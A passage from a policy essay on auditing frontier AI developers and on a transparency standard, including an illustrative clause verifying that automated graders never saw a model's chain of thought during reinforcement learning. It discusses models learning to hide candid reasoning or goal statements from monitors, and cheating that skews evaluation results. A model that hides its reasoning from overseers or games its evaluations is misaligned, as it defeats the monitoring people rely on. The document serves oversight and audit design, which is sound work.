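Neither index compares a company's statements with its internal records, as an auditor would. Suppose that Alder, the chatbot company from the previous section, promises in its safety framework that an outside team will spend ten working days trying to defeat its biology filter before each release. An audit could proceed like this:

1. *Criteria*: the auditor establishes what the company has to meet. Alder's promise of ten working days is specific enough to check.
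2. *Access*: Alder opens its contract with the outside team, the test records, and the messages in which managers approved the release.
3. *Evidence*: the auditor finds that the team started only seven working days before the release. She also checks a random sample of 60 test records and finds no mistakes.
4. *Opinion*: she concludes that Alder followed its framework except for the length of the test. In other cases, an auditor might find full compliance, widespread failure, or too little evidence to decide.
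5. *Publication*: Alder releases her report, perhaps with some details blacked out.

If 5% of Alder's test records were wrong, a random sample of 60 would contain no mistakes only about 5% of the time (0.95^60). The auditor can therefore be fairly confident that the error rate is below 5%, but not that every record is correct.

Her audit also doesn't establish that the filter is safe. If Alder had promised only one day of testing, seven days would have been more than enough to comply.

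### Who chooses the auditor and what the public learns

Outside scrutiny in the United States takes several forms, and only the audit in Illinois is compulsory for frontier developers:

| Arrangement | Who chooses and pays | What the outsider may see | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois audit, from 2028 | The developer | Everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents | A summary and a redacted report |
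| SB 813 assessment in California | The developer, if it wants one | Whatever the contract allows | No duty to publish findings |
| AB 1405 audit in California, from 2029 | The client, from a state register | Whatever the contract allows | Details of the auditor; the report goes to the audited company |
| White House Accord | No enforceable rule | No enforceable rule | No enforceable rule |
| Embedded evaluators | The company admits them; payment depends on the arrangement | What the company agrees to show | What the arrangement allows |
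| Government testing | The company volunteers; the government pays its own staff | What the company agrees to provide | What the agreement allows |

Illinois will require each large frontier developer to have an audit every year from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. According to the Latham & Watkins alert *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the auditor must have experience of employing or contracting experts in frontier safety, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result.

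The auditor assesses whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law and describes any material deviations. The auditor's report must also cover the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for the rules have enough authority to apply them. Auditors must describe their methods and any conflicts of interest.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy. It also sends the redacted copy to the state's emergency agency and attorney general. The auditor's independence is especially important because the auditor may be the only outsider who has seen the redacted material.

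The weakest part of the Illinois design is that the developer chooses and pays its own auditor. An auditor who wants to be rehired next year has a reason to be lenient, even if the fee doesn't depend on this year's result. In an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned pollution auditors to factories, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit than auditors the factories had chosen. The factories also reduced their pollution. The researchers made these changes together, so the experiment doesn't show which mattered most, but Illinois could adopt all three.

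### California's voluntary system

On 9 September 2026, Governor Newsom signed two laws to build a market for AI audits without requiring frontier developers to buy audits. Under SB 813, California's Government Operations Agency must set the criteria for *independent verification organisations* by 1 January 2028. The law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), lets these organisations charge the companies they assess market rates, but payment cannot depend on the result. The assessed companies must not control them.

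Each organisation must report yearly to the agency and the legislature on its methods and on relevant changes in its funding or governance. The law doesn't require it to report its findings about any company, so a developer could commission an assessment and keep an unfavourable result private, unless another law or a contract required publication.

An audit can help a developer in a lawsuit over harm because it is relevant evidence, though it doesn't decide the case. This may persuade some companies to volunteer for audits.

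According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state must open a public register of auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, unregistered auditors may not sell or conduct audits of the internal controls that a company needs to comply with state law. Anyone can report misconduct by a registered auditor, and the state can investigate and remove the auditor from the register.

Auditors may not seek or accept a job with the company while auditing it. They could still join it soon afterwards, and the prospect of such a job could influence the audit.

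Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a non-profit, told CIO Dive that the laws are a first step towards a system in which more audits are required or expected. OpenAI called the laws a step in the right direction but said it would prefer mandatory technical assessments at the federal level.

### Company promises and government tests

At the federal level, outside scrutiny remains voluntary. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, the companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Because the accord is legally unenforceable, a company that hired a lenient auditor or published nothing would risk only criticism. The accord's main value may be that directors who appoint no auditor now have to explain why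 to their shareholders and staff.

*Embedded evaluators* are outsiders who work inside a developer for an extended period. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed them in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* and committed his company to admitting some. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same.

An evaluator present throughout the year can notice problems that an annual auditor would miss, such as a risky model that staff already use internally. But someone who shares an office with the developers may become reluctant to criticise them, and may lose access after doing so. METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish on GPT-5.6 Sol, which shows why an evaluator's contract should protect the right to publish unfavourable conclusions.

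Government testers are not paid by the developer, and they can use classified information. In August 2024, the body that is now NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to major new models before and after release. Later that year, it and its British counterpart published test results for one model from each company. A June 2026 presidential order introduced a voluntary government review of new frontier models, as Latham & Watkins note.

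NIST belongs to the Commerce Department, which has other powers over AI companies. The Future of Life Institute reports that the department used an export-control directive to order the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 within days of its public release in June 2026. A developer may cooperate with government testers partly to avoid such an order, but may hesitate to show them results that could lead to one.

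### Whether SB 53 lacks verification

*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group ARI, argues that without a strong requirement for third-party verification, authorities may enforce California's law only in fairly egregious cases. It cites the California report by Bommasani and colleagues, which called for independent verification and recommended a policy of "trust but verify". SB 53 adopted much more of the trust part of that policy than the verification part.

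*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a November report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends the law as a way to gather evidence. Lawmakers can use what companies disclose to write better rules later, without setting detailed rules too early or leaving people exposed to serious risks in the meantime.

The Carnegie report also says the law empowers government bodies to verify what companies claim. This is a generous reading, since SB 53 gives no authority a routine right to read an unredacted framework or test a model. If companies disclose evidence selectively, the rules lawmakers base on it will be skewed.

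Still, the two sides agree more than their titles suggest. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues say that California should build on SB 53 by strengthening its system for evaluating models. They also argue that early decisions about the details of frameworks and how to sort incident reports will shape the law's effect for years. The attorney general could make a later audit far more useful by insisting now on promises that an auditor can check.

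### Cost, security and competent auditors

Companies object that audits cost money and may favour one method before anyone knows which works. BSA, a software industry group, warned that SB 813 could create an expectation that companies need a state-designated assessor, even where other methods would suit them better. This could happen if large customers began to demand such assessments from small suppliers, although SB 813 does not require anyone to buy one.

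The cost objection is weaker in Illinois, where the duty applies only to developers with annual revenues above $500 million. A $2 million audit would cost the smallest of them 0.4% of revenue. Levi and colleagues add that the delay until 2028 gives companies time to fit the audit into the compliance work they already do for California and New York. States also face administrative costs. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) records an official estimate of $5 million to $10 million a year for an earlier version of that bill.

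Security is a more serious concern. An auditor may see how a model's safeguards work, how the developer protects the model's weights, and which dangerous questions the model can answer. A spy or criminal might find the auditor easier to attack than the developer. Illinois therefore lets developers require auditors to read documents on the developer's premises, and lets them forbid auditors to copy, remove or take notes on the material.

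These precautions can weaken the audit. An auditor without notes may struggle to defend a disputed finding, and a second auditor can't retrace the first auditor's work. One solution would be to keep the notes on the developer's premises, in a sealed archive that neither the auditor nor the developer can alter and that a court or regulator can open.

The shortage of competent auditors is harder to solve. Latham & Watkins point out that financial auditors may know too little about AI safety, while AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or the independence that Illinois requires. Firms that audit cybersecurity could train for the work before 2028. The shortage extends beyond the United States. In a review of 24 countries, the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) found that most were weaker at technical evaluation and verification than at setting up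 institutions.

Because the field is small, people also move between the roles that an audit system has to separate. Since working on the Carnegie report, one of its writers has joined Anthropic, another has joined the California office that receives developers' incident reports, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. Such moves bring expertise to companies and the state, and a strict ban on past connections could exclude many of the few qualified people. Auditors could instead disclose these connections and avoid auditing recent employers.

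The dates make the shortage worse. Illinois's first audit period begins on 1 January 2028. California has until the same day to decide what qualifies an organisation to verify AI systems, and its register of auditors may not open until a year later. Developers preparing for the first Illinois audits will therefore have to judge for themselves who is competent to audit them.

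## What a transparency standard would have to specify

Even a competent auditor can't check a statement that is too vague to be false. A developer that promises "responsible training practices" can claim to have kept its promise almost whatever it does. To make statements checkable, a standards body has to settle ten matters. It can borrow some of the answers from an older scheme, the *software bill of materials* (SBOM), which lists the components of a piece of software so that organisations can quickly find out whether they use a component found to be flawed. *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and 17 partner organisations, sets out what an SBOM should contain.

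### Ten decisions

1. *System and version.* A developer might test a model in March and release a retrained version under the same name in May. A hash of the model's weights would show which version the statement covers, and the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) includes one in its minimum elements for an AI SBOM. The scope also has to be clear about internal use. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to models that the company has released and "in some cases internally", which doesn't settle whether it applies to a particular unreleased model.
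2. *Recipients.* The standard has to name the recipients of each fact. Otherwise a developer could give an auditor the same two paragraphs that it puts on its website.
3. *The exact claim.* Apollo Research has agreed to assess several claims at OpenAI, including "Training did not incentivize subversion", according to the blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. One assessor might test that claim by studying the rewards, and another by studying the training data. With a narrower claim, everyone would know in advance what would disprove it.
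4. *Measure and test conditions.* METR's estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon ranged from 11 hours to over 270, depending on how it counted cheating. If a standard leaves such rules open, a developer can choose the most flattering one after seeing the results.
5. *Evidence.* Nobody can recreate the log of a training run once it is gone, so the standard has to list the records that developers must keep, and for how long. It should also settle the status of what employees say. Apollo may publish information from conversations with OpenAI's staff only if the company formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.
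6. *Redaction.* CISA asks the author of an SBOM to distinguish information that the author doesn't know from information that the author is withholding, since a blank field could mean either. Somebody other than the developer should review what it withholds. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the removal affects its conclusions. Without such a rule, readers can't tell a trade secret from an embarrassment.
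7. *Updates.* A statement can be true when the developer publishes it and false after the next round of training. CISA wants a new SBOM with every software release, and a revised one when the author finds an error. OpenAI has committed to considering updates to its reports on its most capable models at least every six months, and to revising them if further training changes a model's capabilities or new integrations increase the risk, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*.
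8. *Checking.* Each statement should show whether the developer alone vouches for it or an independent assessor has checked it, and who chose and paid the assessor. If both kinds carry the same label, developers have little reason to pay for a check.
9. *Data format.* A customer comparing 50 models needs records that software can read. If every developer publishes a differently organised PDF, somebody has to extract the facts by hand, and will make mistakes.
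10. *Revision.* The standard needs a timetable for changes, a way for outsiders to comment, and a version number that appears on every statement. Otherwise it becomes outdated, or its owners can change a formula after a bad result without readers noticing.

### An illustrative clause on automated graders

The automated graders that score a model's attempts during reinforcement learning are often language models themselves. If a grader sees the model's reasoning trace (its chain of thought), training could teach the model to hide candid reasoning. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* reports that OpenAI, in guidelines from September 2026, recommends not showing the trace to automated graders.

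Developers have broken this rule by accident. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines a case in which OpenAI ran a new automatic detector on past training and found that some graders had access to the trace. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the attempts. At Anthropic, a similar error exposed the trace in 8% of the reinforcement-learning episodes for Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Before discovering the errors, either company could have said in good faith that its graders never saw the trace.

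The following clause is an illustration. No standards body has proposed it.

- *Claim*: "Automated graders did not see the model's reasoning trace during reinforcement learning."
- *Terms*: An automated grader is any program whose output affects the reward for an attempt, or determines whether the developer trains the model on that attempt. It sees the trace if its input contains any part of it, including a summary or translation. A program that only measures the trace's length does not count, but the developer shall declare it.
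- *Training covered*: The claim covers every reinforcement-learning run that contributed to the released weights, including runs by another company whose model the developer built on. It does not cover pre-training, the first and largest stage, or fine-tuning on selected examples. The developer shall state whether it chose such examples by their reasoning or took them from an earlier model with known exposure.
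- *Records*: The developer shall keep a list of all runs, the code that assembled each grader's input, the full input for every attempt, and a log of known exposures. It shall keep them in storage that nobody can alter, for five years after release.
- *Inspection*: The assessor shall compare the list of runs with records of computer use to find missing runs, read the code, and search all grader inputs for text from the traces. The assessor shall also check 200 random attempts per grader by hand, and put a unique phrase into the traces of a short test run to see whether it reaches a grader.
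- *Accidental exposure*: The developer shall report it within 30 days of discovery, with the cause, the dates, the graders, the number and share of attempts, and whether it retrained the model.

The assessor then chooses one of four wordings:

| Finding | Permitted wording |
|---|---|
| No exposure | "We found no case in which an automated grader saw the reasoning trace of this version during reinforcement learning." |
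| Accidental exposure, fully reported | "Automated graders saw the reasoning trace by accident in [share] of attempts. We found no other cases." |
| Deliberate or unreported exposure | "The claim is false." |
| Missing records | "We could not establish whether the claim is true." |

Only the first wording is a pass. It must be followed by the sentence "This does not establish that the reasoning trace is accurate or that the model is safe."

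If a grader saw the trace in 1.5% of attempts, a random sample of 200 attempts would include none of them about 5% of the time (0.985^200), and the sample of 60 from the earlier audit example would include none about 40% of the time. The automatic search covers every attempt, so the manual check mainly tests whether the search works.

Storing every input would be cheap because text takes up little space. Redwood Research suggests that GPT-5.4 Thinking's training run might have involved ten trillion tokens. At roughly four bytes per token, that is about 40 terabytes, a trivial amount for a company that trains frontier models. Protecting the records from theft would probably cost more than storing them.

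Under this clause, the OpenAI and Anthropic models could at best have received the second wording. The OpenAI case shows why a standards body can't yet justify letting developers ignore exposure below a limit of, say, 2% of attempts. OpenAI thought the exposure had done little harm, mainly because access to the trace had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores and the model's monitorability score stayed fairly constant during the affected training. Redwood Research said this removed about 80% of the additional concern that the news had caused.

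However, the evidence does not rule out a scenario the reviewer described, in which the model mentioned a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected attempts and the grader marked it down each time. This would involve only about 15 attempts in a million (1.5% × 0.1%; the review gives a figure ten times as high, apparently by mistake). The model could still learn to stop mentioning such goals, and its monitorability score might not change, because the tests behind the score measure other things. The reviewer estimated perhaps a 3% chance that the training had suppressed this or other worrying content.

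The effect depends on the absolute amount of training as well as the share. In a run of ten trillion tokens, 1.5% would be 150 billion tokens. OpenAI considers the scale of its reinforcement learning commercially sensitive and left it out of its post. The post also didn't make clear whether the published share referred to all of the reinforcement learning or only part of it. Under the illustrative clause, the assessor would see the absolute number, and the public would see the share of all attempts and a note that the developer had withheld the absolute number.

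### A trial with two assessors

Before adopting the clause, the standards body should find out whether two assessors who apply it separately reach the same result. It could do this in six steps:

1. A developer that did not help write the draft provides the records for one finished model, with 50 graders.
2. The organisers make a copy and plant ten exposures in it, each affecting a different grader. Some are obvious, and in others the grader sees only a summary of the trace.
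3. Two assessors from different organisations examine the copy, with the same access and the same number of days. They don't confer.
4. The organisers compare the two sets of findings with each other and with the list of planted exposures.
5. The drafters rewrite whatever caused the disagreements or errors.
6. Two new assessors repeat the trial with different planted exposures, because the first pair now knows what to look for.

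Suppose the first assessor finds nine of the ten exposures and the second finds six of those nine. Neither raises a false alarm, so they agree on 47 of the 50 graders, or 94%. If the trial measured only agreement, the clause would look ready even though the second assessor missed four of the ten exposures.

What the drafters should do depends on why the assessors missed exposures. If the second assessor overlooked three because she didn't count a summary as part of the trace, the definition needs an example. If both assessors missed an exposure because the developer had left that run off its list, the comparison with records of computer use needs more detail. If one assessor ran out of time, the standard may need to set a minimum number of days.

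Organisations that could take part already exist. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will have a team of six working at OpenAI for four months. thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that their access falls short of the employee-level access Sam Altman had promised. Each organisation has its own focus, so these assessments probably won't show whether two assessors would agree on the same claim.

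### Whether one document can serve everyone

The illustrative clause would be useful to an auditor, but most people who use a chatbot have never heard of a grader. Smith and colleagues' survey of end-users, builders and policymakers helps to show whether one document could serve all three groups. The respondents lived in 27 countries, and most joined through an online research platform. The researchers also held a group session with 20 end-users.

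All three groups rated each of the 13 transparency features as important, with averages between 3.97 and 4.75 out of 5. Such ratings are little help in deciding what to put first, because respondents can call everything important. The researchers therefore also asked people to choose the most useful features in particular situations. Everyone first considered a chatbot's answer about the location of the magnetic north pole. End-users then considered a question about a long headache, policymakers a briefing on AI rules, and builders a choice between models for a new product. The table gives the percentage who put each feature among their top three:

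| Feature | North pole (everyone) | Headache (end-users) | Briefing (policymakers) | Choice of model (builders) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sources | 64 | 74 | 73 | 43 |
| Limits on use | 14 | 44 | 18 | 38 |
| Training data | 20 | 22 | 20 | 31 |
| Comparison with other systems | 10 | 9 | 5 | 19 |
| Independent audit | 6 | 4 | 5 | 13 |

Each group had a different second situation, so differences between the last three columns could come from people's roles or from the task. Comparing the same people's answers across their two situations is more informative. The share of end-users who chose limits on use rose from 12% for the north pole to 44% for the headache. The share of builders who chose at least one feature about how a company builds and governs its system, such as training data or audits, rose from 56% to 77%.

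End-users also know much less about the documents developers already publish. Only 29% had heard of or used system cards, compared with 73% of builders and 68% of policymakers. The researchers measured unmet needs by converting each feature's importance rating to a scale of 0 to 100 and subtracting the percentage of people who said their tool had it. The average gap was 35 points for end-users, 22 for policymakers and 17 for builders. Subtracting a percentage from a rating is a rough method, and the calculation left out people who didn't know whether a feature was available (121 people in the case of independent audits).

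Smith and colleagues conclude that no single standard can serve every user and situation. Their results support this if a standard is one document for all readers. Someone asking about a headache needs the source of the answer and a warning about its limits, and a statement about graders would distract from both. But the study didn't test a common record from which developers produce different versions for different readers. The groups broadly agreed on what transparency should achieve, which suggests that such a record could work.

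For the illustrative clause, an authority could receive the full record and a company choosing a model could receive the assessor's wording. The public page could say that an independent assessor had checked how the developer trained the model, and link to the details. The standards body should test that page on end-users before adopting it, rather than rely on policymakers to guess what the public wants. About a third of the policymakers in the study prioritised knowing that AI had produced something, compared with 13–15% of end-users and builders.

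### The case for specifying early

The strongest reason not to wait for a standard is that an early one could preserve records before anyone agrees on how to judge them. OpenAI could search its past training runs for exposed traces only because it still had enough information about them. A developer that starts keeping such records in 2029 won't be able to answer questions about a model it trained in 2027, even if it wants to.

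Early standards also make results comparable before each company has built its own systems. A developer with years of logs in one format will find it expensive to change and will argue for a standard that matches what it already has.

Without a public standard, one company's method may become the default. One reason OpenAI released part of its monitorability test suite was to help the field standardise its measurements. The release is useful, and no other company has to adopt the tests, but some tests in the suite rely on private or restricted data. If everybody adopted the tests merely because they came first, others would be judging OpenAI's models by a measure OpenAI designed.

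A standard also gives legislators a document to refer to. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers of products with digital elements to include a software bill of materials (SBOM) in their technical documentation. That rule would have been much harder to write if the software industry had not already known what an SBOM was. A law on AI could similarly require a statement about graders and leave the definition of a grader to the standard, which could change without a new vote in parliament.

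### The case for waiting

The measures are immature. Researchers use the name "monitorability" for several different formulas, and the OpenAI case shows that a stable score can leave an important question unanswered. GPT-5.4 Thinking would have met a standard that required only that score, and readers might have concluded that the exposed traces didn't matter.

A premature standard can also lock developers into the wrong practice. Companies would train staff and build software to follow the clause on graders, and auditors would sell inspections. If models later did most of their reasoning without writing it down, the clause would protect a trace that contained little of interest, but many people would still have a reason to keep the clause. Formal revision is also slow. ISO/IEC 12792 took almost four years from proposal to publication, while the industry went through several generations of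 models.

Developers may also optimise for whatever the standard measures. The illustrative clause would allow a company to hide the trace from its automated graders and have human raters score it instead. The company could also fine-tune the model on examples with attractive reasoning and still pass, as long as it declared how it chose the examples.

Redwood Research thinks it would be a mistake to focus too much on preventing training on a model's reasoning trace, because other influences may matter more. Examples include rewards for final answers and imitation of an earlier model's uninformative reasoning. A standard that covered only graders could draw attention and money away from these problems.

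These objections apply mainly to measures and pass marks. They are much weaker against a rule requiring developers to identify the version they tested, keep their training logs, and say whether a missing figure is unknown or secret. Such records would remain useful even if researchers replaced every current measure.

### Five years of software bills of materials

When the US minimum elements for a software bill of materials (SBOM) were first published in 2021, the available tools could not reliably trace every component. The guidance therefore covered only the components that a product used directly, and called for recipients to tolerate mistakes. The 2026 version covers all components, including those inside other components, and states that recipients can expect accurate data. It has 17 data fields, ten of them new.

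Experience also revealed weak definitions. The 2021 version asked for a "supplier name", which could mean either the company that wrote a component or one that only distributed it. The new version asks for the "component producer" and acknowledges that some ambiguity remains. It also drops one of the three original data formats because few people used it. The remaining two, SPDX and CycloneDX, are common open formats, and the guidance tells recipients to accept any format that is widely used and compatible.

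CISA published a draft of the revision for public comment in August 2025 and the final version in July 2026. HSToday's *CISA Updates Software Bill of Materials Guidance to Strengthen Supply Chain Security* reports that the final version incorporated feedback from more than 90 comments.

A software bill of materials (SBOM) carries a digital signature, but the minimum elements for one don't cover checking whether the list is accurate and complete. Buyers can partly make up for this with software that scans a finished program for unlisted components. No comparable tool can determine from a finished AI model what its graders saw, so a standard for training claims would need rules on records and inspection from the start.

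The US guidance applies to AI software but adds no fields specific to AI. The G7 list adds seven groups of them, covering the SBOM itself, the system, its models, datasets, infrastructure, security and performance. The list is voluntary and omits implementation details. One field describes how the developer trained the model, usually through a link to documentation. A developer could put the assessor's wording there, but the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group doesn't ask whether graders saw the trace.

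The group also considered a field for how autonomously a system can act, which would help people estimate the damage if an attacker took it over. It left this out, partly because countries may treat autonomy differently. ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency, expects the list to change as AI develops (*Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence*, 2026).

### Terms first, thresholds later

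The history of the SBOM suggests a middle course, in which a standards body fixes the parts that are likely to last and adds the rest as evidence accumulates:

- *In the first stage*, it would adopt definitions, version identifiers, the list of records, the rules on redaction and an open data format. The illustrative clause could belong here if it passed the trial, because it concerns what happened during training and needs no score.
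- *In the second stage*, developers would report results from named measures, such as a monitorability score, with the test conditions. There would be no minimum score. The measures would be in an annex that the body could revise every year without reopening the main text.
- *In the third stage*, it would set thresholds, but only for measures that had predicted real problems in models from several developers.

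This would give companies the stability they need to build record-keeping systems, while leaving researchers free to improve the measures. It would also reduce but not eliminate the temptation to optimise for a score, since customers would still compare published results.

The main danger is that the third stage never comes. Developers could publish comparable records of poor practice for years and cite their compliance with the standard when anyone asked for more. The body could set a date, perhaps two years after the first stage, by which it must either adopt a threshold for each measure or publish its reasons for not adopting one. The two versions of the US guidance were five years apart, which would be too long for AI.

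Work on a threshold for the illustrative clause could begin now. OpenAI has trained models with various amounts of exposure to see when their reasoning changes. In all but one of these experiments, the exposure affected more samples than in any of the released models, and the measured properties did not change. Redwood Research wants OpenAI to repeat the experiments with properties closer to its concerns, such as whether a model stops making rare statements about harmful goals. If several developers ran such tests and published the results, a standards body could begin to set a limit on accidental exposure.
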